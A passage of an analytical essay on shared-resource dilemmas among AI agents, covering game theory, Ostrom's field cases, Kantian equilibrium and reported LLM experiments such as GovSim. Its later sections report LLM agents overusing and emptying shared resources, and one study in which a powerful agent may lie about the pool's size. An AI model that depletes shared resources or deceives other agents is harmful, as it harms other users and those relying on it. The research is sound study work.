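The agents also have to trust each other enough to begin. Suppose two agents have the payoffs of 10, 20 and 4, and an agent that holds back while the other overuses gets nothing in that round. With a discount factor of 0.9, each gets 100 in total if both begin with restraint. If only one begins by overusing, it gets 56 and the other gets 36. If both begin by overusing, each gets 40.

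An agent that begins with restraint therefore gains 44 if the other does the same and loses 4 if the other doesn't. Restraint is worth trying if there is at least a 1 in 12 chance that the other agent will hold back. For a less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.7, the gain shrinks to 4 while the possible loss stays at 4, so it needs to think that the chance is at least 50%.

Members of a large group need much more confidence in one another. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends him 10 dollars, but who will keep whatever they send if even one of them doesn't pay. All the men would gain if everyone paid, but Lewis thinks it practically certain that the millionaire will never have to share his fortune. A convention that collapses after a single breach puts the users of a resource in a similar position, so a large group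 would do better with one that can survive a few cheaters.

### Patient rivals without an agreement

Agents that care about the future can still overuse a resource if they don't respond to each other's past behaviour. Levhari and Mirman showed this in *The Great Fish War* (1980) with a model of two countries that fish the same stock. In the model, each country takes the other's fishing into account, but its catch depends only on the current stock, not on what the other country did before, so neither can reward restraint or punish overuse.

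Payoffs in the model are logarithmic, so a 1% larger catch is worth the same to a country whether its catch is large or small. If a fraction x of a full stock stays in the water, the next round starts with x^α of a full stock. With α = 0.5, a quarter of a full stock grows back to half.

Let k be α times the discount factor. In equilibrium, each user catches (1 − k)/k units for every unit the group leaves in the water, so n users leave a share k/(n − (n − 1)k) of the stock. With α = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, k is 0.45 and each user catches about 1.22 units for each unit left. A single owner then leaves 45% of the stock, two users leave about 29%, and five leave about 14%.

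The table shows where the stock settles, with a full stock counted as 100.

| Users | Share of stock left each round | Long-run stock at start of round | Total catch per round | Catch per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 45% | 45 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Two rivals | 29% | 29 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Five rivals | 14% | 14 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

If five rivals took over from a single owner at a stock of 45, the stock would fall to 25 after one round, 19 after two, and eventually 14. Each rival would then catch 2.4 units a round. If they fished as a single owner would and shared the catch equally, each would get 5.

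Greater patience barely helps. Even with a discount factor very close to 1, five rivals leave only 17% of the stock, while a single owner leaves 50%. When one rival spares a fish, the other four take most of the extra growth, however much they all value the future. Their stock survives at a low level, so this failure is milder than the empty lake. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also computed a selfish benchmark for their energy reserve.

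So the agents must be patient and also make their future use depend on what the others have done. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added this to the same fishery by letting the countries threaten to return to the memoryless equilibrium if anyone breaks an agreement. He concluded that such threats can leave the countries better off, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much they can still cooperate.

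Cave also required that the countries wouldn't all prefer to renegotiate the agreement. Grim threats are weak on this point because, after a breach, everyone, including the victims, may be better off forgiving the offender and starting again. An agent that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the rule. Artificial agents could perhaps commit to a punishment more firmly than people can, for example by publishing code that carries it out automatically, but their operators could still change the code.

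Patience can also make cooperation harder. Wiseman (2016) studied firms that can drive each other into bankruptcy and found that patient firms could not collude. A patient firm will endure a price war if it has a good enough chance of ending up with the whole market. Suppose two agents share the lake and get 25 units each a round, and one of them has a 60% chance of driving the other out for good. A short fight would then give it an expected 30 units a round in the long run. The usual argument for patience assumes that all the agents will survive the punishment, which may be wrong if some can run out of money or computing power.

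### Ostrom's evidence from the field

Like Feeny and colleagues, Ostrom objected that models of the tragedy treat the rules as fixed, although the users of a pasture or a fishery can often change them. Faysse made a related criticism in 2005, arguing that economists had shown many ways users could avoid the tragedy under given rules but had done much less work on how users make new ones.

Making new rules takes time. The members of Alanya's cooperative needed more than a decade of trial and error to work out their rotation, and they had to map the sites so that nets at one would not block the fish from the next. Ostrom doubts that central officials could have done this without full-time staff in the area for a long period.

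Monitoring took almost no effort under the rotation, but a limit on quantity usually needs more deliberate checking. In the Swiss village of Törbel, another of Ostrom's cases, a rule from 1517 allows each household to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it can feed over the winter. A local official can fine households that send too many, and he keeps half of each fine.

Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, which includes the account of Alanya, draws eight design principles from long-lasting commons. In these commons, it is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people who must follow them can help to change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. Users have a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government respects their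 right to organise. Large systems are made up of smaller, nested ones.

Two of these principles, monitoring and graduated penalties, fit the theory of repeated games. Monitoring shortens the time a user can benefit from a breach. Small penalties discourage cheating without destroying the convention, whereas a grim trigger would end Alanya's rotation over one misplaced net. Small penalties also reassure the other users that they aren't the only ones holding back. Ostrom used "quasi-voluntary compliance" to describe people who follow a rule without being forced to each time, but only as long as they see that most others follow it and that offenders risk a penalty.

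These cases are weak evidence that self-interest is enough without sanctions, because the fishers and villagers punished each other, cared about their reputations and often expected to spend their lives in the same place. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner later studied the question in the laboratory.

Some of them also had outside support. Alanya's fishers signed the list of fishing sites each year and deposited it with the mayor and the local gendarmes, and officials of the cooperative relied on national legislation to justify their role. Ostrom's alternative to Hardin's game is a binding contract that the herders write themselves and pay an outsider to enforce. She warns that it can fail if they misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed, if their monitoring breaks down, or if the enforcer doesn't act when needed.

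## The case that individual goals must yield

Self-interest protects a shared resource only while an agent has something to lose by breaking the convention. A selfish agent has no reason to hold back in a round it knows is the last, or when nobody can see a breach. An agent whose goal yields to the resource would hold back even then. But "yielding" can mean at least three things, which require different information and protect different things.

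### Three ways to yield

An agent can treat sustainable use as a hard limit, pursuing its task freely up to that limit and stopping there, however useful another unit would be. Its task is then a subordinate goal in the sense used here. On the lake, such an agent takes at most 10 units a round. It has to know the limit and its own share, but not what the other agents want.

An agent can also put a weight on the other agents' payoffs. With a weight of 0.5, it gives up 1 unit of its own payoff whenever doing so raises the others' total payoff by more than 2 units. To work out how its use affects each of the others, it needs to know something about their payoffs as well as about the resource.

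Alternatively, an agent can take the amount it would like everyone to take. On the lake, it compares what it would get if all five agents took 8, 10 or 12 units each, and picks the amount that is best for itself. It needs to know only its own payoff and how the resource responds to total use. It doesn't have to care about the others, though the result is good only if they choose in the same way.

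Patient agents on the lake would take 10 units under any of these approaches, but impatient ones would not. The fish double each round, so leaving one in the water is worthwhile only if two fish next round are worth more than one now, which requires a discount factor above 0.5. With a factor of 0.4, a catch of 10 units every round is worth only 16.7 units today, so each agent would rather that all five split the lake at once and took 20 each. Giving the others full weight wouldn't change that preference, because caring about other users protects the resource only as far as those users want it to last. Only agents with a hard limit would leave the fish.

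### How much weight is enough

Suppose n agents share a service that becomes less useful to everyone as total use X rises, so that each unit of use is worth A − bX. An agent that uses x units gets x(A − bX). If it also puts a weight w on each other agent's payoff, it maximises

x(A − bX) + w(X − x)(A − bX).

One more unit brings the agent A − bX. It also lowers the value of every unit in use by b, which costs the agent bx and the others b(X − x). The agent counts the others' loss at weight w, so it stops where

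A − bX = bx + wb(X − x).

If all the agents are alike, x is X/n, and total use comes to

X = (A/b) × n/(n + 1 + w(n − 1)).

The group as a whole gets X(A − bX), which is highest when X = A/(2b). Dividing total use by this group optimum gives

2n/(n + 1 + w(n − 1)).

For ten agents, the results are as follows.

| Weight on each other agent | Total use ÷ group optimum | Group payoff, share of the maximum |
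|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

Half-weight agents recover most of what selfish agents waste, even in large groups. As the number of agents grows, the ratio rises towards 2 for selfish agents but only towards 1.33 for half-weight agents.

Whether that is enough depends on how much use the resource can bear. Let A be 100 and b be 1, so the group optimum is 50 units. Ten half-weight agents use 64.5 units. If the resource can renew 70 units a round, it will last, and even a weight of 0.37 would be enough. If it can renew only 55, the agents need a weight of 0.8. If it can renew only 40, even full weight fails, because the agents still use 50 units if they consider only this round's payoffs.

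So partial yielding can be enough when capacity is ample, but not near the limit. Small excesses also add up when each round draws on the same stock. With a weight of 0.9, the ten agents use about 52 units a round. The lake can replace at most 50 units a round, and taking that much from it would empty it in round five.

Agents that look ahead can do better. Long (2019) models agents with moral scruples who share a renewable resource, and examines how their separate choices can be efficient at every point in time. Looking ahead also makes small weights more powerful. If an agent on the lake counts the other four agents' later losses at weight w, the condition for keeping to 10 units becomes

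δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 + 4w).

The required discount factor falls from 0.83 for a selfish agent to 0.71 for one that gives each other agent's payoff a weight of 0.25, and to 0.63 at a weight of 0.5. The effect is larger in big groups, because a grab that destroys the lake hurts every other agent in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a weight of only 0.1 raises the largest workable group from 9 agents to 81. So where a convention already exists and a breach would destroy the resource, self-interest plus a little concern for the others can be enough, and agents don't have to put the resource first.

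### Choosing for everyone at once

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Roemer turned this idea into a game theory concept in *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010) and later set out a simpler version for identical agents in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2019). In this version, called simple Kantian equilibrium, each agent takes the amount it would most like all of them to take.

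In the service example with ten agents, if everyone uses x units, each gets a payoff of x(A − 10bx). This is highest when x = A/(20b), which makes total use A/(2b), the group optimum. Identical agents therefore use the same amount as they would if they gave full weight to each other's payoffs, even though each considers only its own.

Roemer proves that the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other pattern of use would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Suppose some other pattern were better for at least one agent and worse for none. If the others all cut back to the level of the agent that uses the least in that pattern, that agent would be no worse off, since their use only harms it. It would then like everyone using that equal amount at least as much as everyone using the Kantian amount, and some agent would strictly prefer a change, which contradicts the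 definition of the Kantian amount.

Agents with different needs won't agree on a single amount for everyone, so Roemer has them think in proportions. An agent that considers fishing 5% more asks whether it would like everyone to fish 5% more. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no agent wants everyone to scale their use up or down by the same factor.

Suppose two agents share the service, again with A = 100 and b = 1, but using it also takes effort. The effort of using x units is x²/2 for one agent and x² for the other.

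| | Low-cost agent's use | High-cost agent's use | Low-cost agent's payoff | High-cost agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 27.3 | 18.2 | 1,116 | 661 |
| Both Kantian | 25.0 | 12.5 | 1,250 | 625 |

Total use falls from 45.5 to 37.5 units and the combined payoff rises from 1,777 to 1,875, but the high-cost agent's payoff falls. A Pareto-efficient outcome can leave some agents worse off than the free-for-all it replaces, and this agent would have good reason to refuse the convention unless the other agent compensated it.

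The question an agent should ask also depends on how the group divides what it produces. Asking whether everyone should scale their effort by the same proportion works when each agent keeps its own catch. Roemer contrasts this with hunters who share their catch equally and so are tempted to do too little. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap should ask whether he would like everyone to take one.

Roemer thinks that many people naturally ask the simple question, but he doesn't claim that societies have discovered the scaling version. He suggests that an adviser might recommend it to a fishing community, and admits that the adviser would need to know the fishers' preferences unless some process led them there without help. He doesn't think Kantian choice is rational in a one-off encounter. People need to want to cooperate, understand why acting together helps, and trust that most others will do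 the same. Researchers have tried putting the question into LLM agents' prompts. Artificial agents could do the calculation easily, but trust may be harder to establish.

### How designers have built yielding agents

*Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985) called early distributed AI's reliance on shared aims the benevolent agent assumption. A page on early research at Hebrew University credits the paper with coining the term "benevolent agents". Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that real agents often serve different owners. An automated secretary, for example, has to agree on a meeting time with other secretaries while representing its own employer's wishes. Even robots building a space station together can clash over details when fuel runs low.

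They proposed deals instead. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept. If an outcome is on every list, the agents have a deal, and if there are several, a fair arbiter chooses one. On the lake, "everyone takes 10" could be on all five lists. But the agents must then carry out their parts, so the proposal assumes a binding force that voluntary conventions lack. If we instead assume that the agents are benevolent, we assume there is no conflict to resolve, and Hogg's work suggests that even a common goal isn't sufficient.

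A designer who controls all the agents can also choose what each one tries to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, studied how to choose rewards so that agents that learn by trial and error serve the system as a whole. Rewarding every agent with the group's total payoff gives the others full weight, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell what its own actions contributed. Suppose each of 100 agents independently adds or subtracts 1 from the total at random. The other 99 together typically move it by about 10, which obscures the effect of any one agent.

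Wolpert and Tumer therefore look for rewards that clearly reflect an agent's own actions, and that rise when the agent changes its behaviour exactly when the group's payoff rises. In the service example, a designer could do this by rewarding each agent with the group's payoff minus what the group would get without that agent. If nine agents use 5 units each and the tenth goes from 5 to 10, its own payoff rises from 250 to 450, but this reward falls from 25 to 0. The method suits a company that runs all the agents on a service, but doesn't help when the agents belong to different organisations that each choose their own agent's reward.

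Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, tested the effect of giving weight to responsibility in simulated teams of 60 agents. Each week, the agents received team tasks, and some also received better-paid outside offers that clashed with those tasks. An agent that took an offer kept the extra income, while the whole team shared the cost of the broken commitment. When deciding whether to accept an offer, agents weighed income against "brownie points", a private measure of how responsible they had been, which they gained by refusing and lost by accepting.

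The weight on brownie points that gave the highest average income depended on the team's rules. It was 10% when the most reliable agents got the most valuable tasks, and zero when unreliable agents instead took a pay cut on some tasks. Grosz and colleagues suspect that agents could predict their losses more accurately under the pay cuts, so they needed less weight on brownie points to behave well. When the weight was too high, agents turned down offers that would have left them better off on average, even after counting the team's loss.

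In mixed teams under the first set of rules, agents that ignored brownie points earned slightly more than those that used them, because responsible teammates kept the shared costs down. But a team in which every agent ignored brownie points earned less than a team that used them, and both types of agent earned more as the proportion of responsible agents grew. Grosz and colleagues concluded that designers would gain little by building less responsible agents. That is encouraging, but these agents also faced penalties for unreliability, and they were breaking commitments to a team rather than depleting a shared resource.

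Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, tried to give agents character rather than a fixed weight. In his simulation, 100 agents crossed bridges each day to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. They could rescue each other, share food and tell each other where it was. Each agent had levels of courage, generosity and honesty, which it adjusted according to what it found rewarding.

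Agents that found only selfish acts rewarding had a death rate of 3.04 on Stenseke's scale, compared with 2.45 for agents that didn't learn. Agents that sought praise and avoided blame reached 2.22, and those with a mix of selfish and selfless rewards did best, at 1.84. Stenseke attributes the praise-seeking agents' modest result partly to recklessness, since they attempted dangerous rescues and gave away food they needed. Full self-sacrifice was therefore not the best design, even for the group. The simulation is weaker evidence about conservation, since any number of agents could eat on the right island without using up the food.

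### Agents that do not yield

Stenseke warns that selfish agents would exploit selfless ones in a mixed population, but he tested only populations with a single type of reward. The service example shows how serious this exploitation could be, depending on how the other agents yield. If ten agents each use 5 units, each gets 250. Suppose one becomes selfish and the other nine respond in their own way.

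| How the nine yield | Use by each of the nine | Use by the selfish agent | Total use | Payoff to each of the nine | Payoff to the selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 138 | 756 |
| Weight of 0.5 | 3.4 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 119 | 1,189 |
| Weight of 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |

Agents that give the others full weight keep cutting their own use to make room for the selfish agent, until they use nothing. Total use stays at 50, so the resource is safe, but only the selfish agent uses it. A hard limit protects the other nine agents better but the resource less well. Even with the limit, the selfish agent triples its payoff, a much larger temptation than the small gains in Grosz and colleagues' experiment.

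The nine can still get more than the 83 each agent would get if everyone were selfish. With a hard limit, yielding agents get 138 each alongside one selfish agent and 100 alongside two, but only 81 alongside three. Grosz and colleagues also report that Jennings and a co-author found moderate concern for teammates beneficial even when some agents are purely selfish. A group of yielding agents can therefore still benefit from yielding with a few exploiters present, though each yielding agent would earn more by becoming selfish too.

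Agents can limit this by yielding only if enough others do. Roemer calls people who do so conditional Kantians, and he thinks this may explain why many people recycle once they see that enough of their neighbours do. The group's stability then depends on how many others each agent requires. Suppose one of ten agents always yields, the next yields if at least one other does, the next requires two others, and so on up to an agent that requires all nine. All ten can yield together. But if the first agent becomes selfish, the agent that requires nine others stops yielding, then the one that requires eight, and so on until none yield. If each had required only five others, the remaining nine would have continued to yield.

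Yielding loses some of its appeal when an agent does it only if others do, because the agent then has to observe them. Such an agent also stops protecting the resource when too many others cheat. An agent that yields unconditionally is easier to exploit, but it can keep a convention going while more cautious agents decide whether to join.

### Unused shares

A hard limit can waste capacity. If two of ten agents have no work this round and the other eight stop at 5 units each, total use is 40 instead of 50. In the service example, this reduces the group's payoff only slightly, from 2,500 to 2,400. The loss is larger for a pool of credits that expires at midnight, where a fifth of the day's supply would go unused while other agents waited.

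Agents that give each other full weight avoid this without exchanging messages. When two stop using the service, the other eight raise their use to 6.25 each, and the total returns to 50. But a selfish agent can crowd them out, because they adjust to total use regardless of why it changed.

A simple fix is to keep the hard limit and let idle agents offer their shares to others for the round. Agents would have little reason to lie about being idle, because an agent that gives away a share it needs only hurts itself. But the agents need a way to communicate and a rule for who gets the spare units, or two agents may take the same ones. With a stock such as fish, they should also check whether the stock needs time to recover more than other users need the spare units.

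### Who sets the limit

Someone has to decide how much each agent may take, and Kantian reasoning doesn't always settle it. With ten agents and no effort costs, the multiplicative rule fixes total use at 50 units but not the shares. One agent could use 32 units and the other nine 2 each, and none of them would want to scale everyone's use up or down, although the agent using 32 may well like this convention more than the others do.

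Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, show that the problem is general. The outcome depends on how the agents' actions are measured, for instance whether an agent scales its whole use or only its use above a guaranteed minimum. Any efficient outcome in which every agent takes part can be made a Kantian equilibrium by choosing suitable minimums. Whoever sets the minimums therefore has much influence over who gets what, even if every agent follows the same moral rule.

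Equal shares suit only agents with equal needs. Dividing a resource in proportion to declared need rewards exaggeration. If ten agents with equal needs divide 50 units this way and one claims three times its real need, it gets 12.5 units and the others get about 4.2 each. Basing shares on past use instead favours whoever used the most before the limit existed.

None of this requires an outside enforcer. A service provider could publish a limit for each agent without penalising those that exceed it, or the operators could negotiate one among themselves. But an agent programmed to respect "the limit" has to identify whose limit applies, and an operator who thinks the shares are unfair can write a different number into the agent's instructions.

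## What happens when agents are given selfish or shared goals

An operator can change an LLM agent's goal by changing a sentence in its instructions. Researchers can therefore test whether agents have to put a shared resource before their own tasks by giving groups different goals and seeing how long the resource lasts. In these tests, agents with selfish goals have often ruined the resource. But they have often hurt themselves by doing so, so selfishness alone cannot explain what they did.

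### A lake fished by language models

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Its main scenario is almost the same as the lake used here, with tons of fish as units and months as rounds. The agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it in a group chat. A run lasts up to 12 months, but fishing ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

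Each agent is instructed to optimise its own income over many months, with no mention of a last month. The agents' goals are therefore selfish but long-term, and in theory five patient agents can keep to 10 tons each, but most groups failed to. GPT-4o, the most successful model, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across the three scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in only 1. Smaller models usually emptied the resource in the first month, before they could talk.

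Many models seem to have been unable to predict the effects of their catches. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. This is only a correlation, and stronger models tend to be better at everything, but it suggests that poor planning caused at least some of the failures.

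When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. More than half of what the agents said in the chats was negotiation, and they usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable amount.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalization, which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same, much as in Roemer's simple Kantian rule. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, groups with this sentence lasted four months longer, and each agent collected 29 more units.

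The sentence didn't change each agent's goal of maximising its own income, so this isn't clear evidence that agents should yield. It also told the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them couldn't work out for themselves and which would be as useful to a patient selfish agent as to a moral one. To separate the two effects, one would have to give some agents only the amount and others only the moral question.

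*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and found the same pattern. Without the extra sentence, five copies of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month by catching 20 tons each, but with it they each caught 10 tons a month for the full year. The sentence also made the fish last twelve months instead of one or two for GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models. Two Llama 2 models emptied the lake in the first month with or without the sentence, while GPT-4-turbo caught exactly 10 tons per agent in both cases.

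The description of the problem also affected how the models behaved. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where residents have to take out the rubbish as it piles up. They describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent, yet several models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for 12 months, and some discussed a rota. A model that manages a fishery badly may therefore do well with a different resource, and the reverse is presumably also true.

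### Newer models on a shrinking lake

DeepSeek-V3, which Curvo and colleagues added to the comparison, fished almost perfectly without any extra prompt. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version of the lake. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round and drops out if it cannot cover this from its catch or savings. Rehm also let some groups write their own laws, but the results here come from groups that could only talk.

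With a full-sized lake, the agents together need 35 units a round and can safely take 50. Even so, the lake and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in only 72.5% of 40 runs, and only 52.5% of runs ended without an agent dropping out for lack of fish. In a second version, the lake's capacity falls over time from 100 units to 65, and there are just enough fish over the whole run for everyone if the agents save some of the early surplus. The lake lasted in only 20% of those runs, and only 5% ended without an agent dropping out.

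Newer models do better than most of those from 2024, but they still overfish a lake that has plenty for everyone. Unlike the energy agents, whose demand was fixed, Rehm's agents could save extra fish for a later shortage, so they had a reason to take more than they needed at the time.

### An energy reserve under scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each of their four energy agents to keep its own service running. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken, but the researchers warned them in the prompt that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for all four.

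Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, so it is 2.75 kWh short even if it stores the whole surplus. Together, the four agents need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30 kWh, the level at which it renews fastest. An agent can store its surplus, give some of it to the reserve, request energy, or switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. If it is still short, it buys the rest from the grid, which is expensive.

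With this need fixed, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the renewal rate and measured overuse by the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve ended the night below the level at which it renews fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty throughout. The table shows averages over ten runs of 24 rounds each.

| Model | Peak renewal 13.75 kWh | Peak renewal 11 kWh | Peak renewal 10 kWh | Peak renewal 9.17 kWh |
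|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

In the harshest condition, the reserve practically ran out in 29 of 30 runs. On average, this first happened in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. An empty reserve doesn't renew itself, so the agents had to rely on the grid. They bought over 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

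To save the reserve in that condition, each agent would have had to switch off only about 0.5 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand each night, because their combined need exceeded peak renewal by less than 2 kWh. Once the reserve was empty, each had to switch off or buy 2.75 kWh every night, more than five times as much.

When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, Gemini's gap in the harshest condition fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT and Grok did no better than before. All three models still let the reserve fall below the level at which it renews fastest.

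### Selfishness or short-sightedness

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what selfish agents would do if they planned well, to check whether the depletion was simply a bad equilibrium. Each of these agents chooses how much to contribute, switch off and request to get the best service for itself, and gives no weight to the other three. The result depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Reserve gap at peak renewal of 10 kWh | Reserve gap at peak renewal of 9.17 kWh |
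|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, selfish agents preserve the reserve in every condition, and so does a planner who chooses for all four. With a factor of 0.90, the selfish agents deplete it under scarcity. The difference compounds over time, so service ten rounds from now counts for about 60% of its value at 0.95 but only 35% at 0.90.

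The LLM agents' gaps match those of selfish agents with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92, so the LLM agents behaved like impatient agents despite instructions to keep their service going for the whole run. This suggests that short-sighted agents can drain a shared reserve that equally selfish but more patient agents would preserve.

This conclusion is tentative because the match doesn't show what went on inside the models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews, and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. The agents also didn't know how long the run would last, so an agent that expected a short run had good reason to be impatient.

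The computed agents also fail to match the LLM agents in another test, which made the reserve renew faster and raised demand to 16.2 kWh, again 20% above peak renewal. Computed agents with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of only 0.193, while the LLM agents had gaps of 0.63 to 0.72. Either the LLM agents were even less patient than a discount factor of 0.90 implies, or impatience was only part of the problem.

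The calculation may also overstate how well patient, selfish agents share the reserve. Each agent in the calculation requests a fixed fraction of what it needs, however full the reserve is, so the others don't take more when one agent saves energy. In Levhari and Mirman's fishery model, rivals catch more when there are more fish, and even very patient ones run the stock down. The cap on each agent's need makes the energy reserve easier to share than a fishery, but the fixed fractions probably make sharing look easier than it is.

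### Selfish and collective instructions side by side

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test agents with a shared goal, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared selfish and shared goals directly in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to devise strategies for a shared-resource game. Some prompts called for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested", and others for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". Each model then turned its strategies into short programs. These play without further calls to the model, so Willis and colleagues could run groups of up to 256.

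In each of the game's 20 rounds, an agent takes either a modest share of a shared stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest share, they use half the stock and it grows back in full, but if everyone takes double from a full stock, they destroy it permanently. The agents cannot talk, and they know only how many others took the modest share in the previous round.

Groups built on Claude or GPT did well at every size when all their strategies were collective, and did worse as selfish strategies replaced collective ones. Gemini groups of four did well with any mix, including all selfish. But with 64 agents, even all-collective Gemini groups scored only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best.

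The models produced different strategies from the same instructions, which helps explain this. Willis and colleagues tested the strategies in a shorter four-player game against every possible sequence of moves by the other players. Collective strategies held back 67% of the time for GPT, 51% for Claude and 33% for Gemini. Claude's selfish strategies held back 28% of the time, so Gemini's collective strategies were only slightly more restrained than Claude's selfish ones. Many of those sequences would rarely come up in real play, but the comparison shows that an instruction to be prosocial leaves a lot to the model's interpretation, much more than a hard limit does.

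Collective goals can also lead to wasted effort. In another game, a group avoids a disaster if half its members contribute, and further contributions achieve nothing. Groups with only collective strategies contributed too much and did worse than groups in which about half the strategies were collective.

### When users copy whoever earns most

An agent that yields may protect the resource but lose its users to a product whose agent takes more. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude for their agent. After each set of games, every user compared earnings with a random other user, and was more likely to copy that user's choice if that user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

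| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Payoff score, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Payoff score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Contributions to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

In large groups, selfish agents took over in all three games and payoffs collapsed. In small groups, the shared resource did well even though 44% of users ended up with selfish agents. Nearly all of these agents were Gemini's, whose selfish strategies work well in groups of four.

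Group size matters partly because a single agent does less damage to the resource in a larger group. Suppose everyone holds back except one agent, which doubles its share. In a group of four, a full stock starts the next round about 16% lower. In a group of 64, it starts less than 1% lower. The greedy agent gains just as much in the larger group but bears only a small part of the damage.

Collective agents are also more likely to be grouped only with each other when groups are small. If half the users choose collective agents, about 1 in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective. Such groups earn well, and other users copy them. A random group of 64 will almost always include selfish agents, which exploit the collective ones.

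Reid and colleagues' warning that greedy agents will drive out restrained ones therefore looks right for large groups of strangers, but less so for small ones. The simulation leaves out much that would slow this down, such as switching costs and brand loyalty, and it assumes users can see what others earn. Willis and colleagues present the simulation as a sign of risk, not a forecast. They also found the results depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, though large groups still carried the greater risk.

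### One agent that can take everything

The agents in these experiments had equal power, so each had some reason to worry about what the others would do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) instead studies agents with unequal power. Four agents share a pool of 120 units, and what they leave doubles after each round, up to 120. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. The agents cannot talk, but they know how many of the 12 rounds remain.

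In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and each may take up to 30. In the boss version, one agent chooses after seeing what the other three took, but has the same cap. In the king version, the last agent to choose may take everything that is left, so the pool survives only if the king holds back. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

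The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 groups always survived under a boss who could take at most 30, but never under a king, who had no such cap. Groups built on GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini did not survive even with the cap.

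A patient selfish king would also hold back, so restraint alone does not show that a king cares about its subjects. Suppose the other three take 15 each, which leaves 75. If the king also takes 15, it earns 20 that round and the pool refills. If it takes all 75, it earns 25 and the game ends. Taking everything gains the king 5 once but loses it 20 in every later round, so it should hold back as long as its discount factor is above 0.2 and more rounds are likely.

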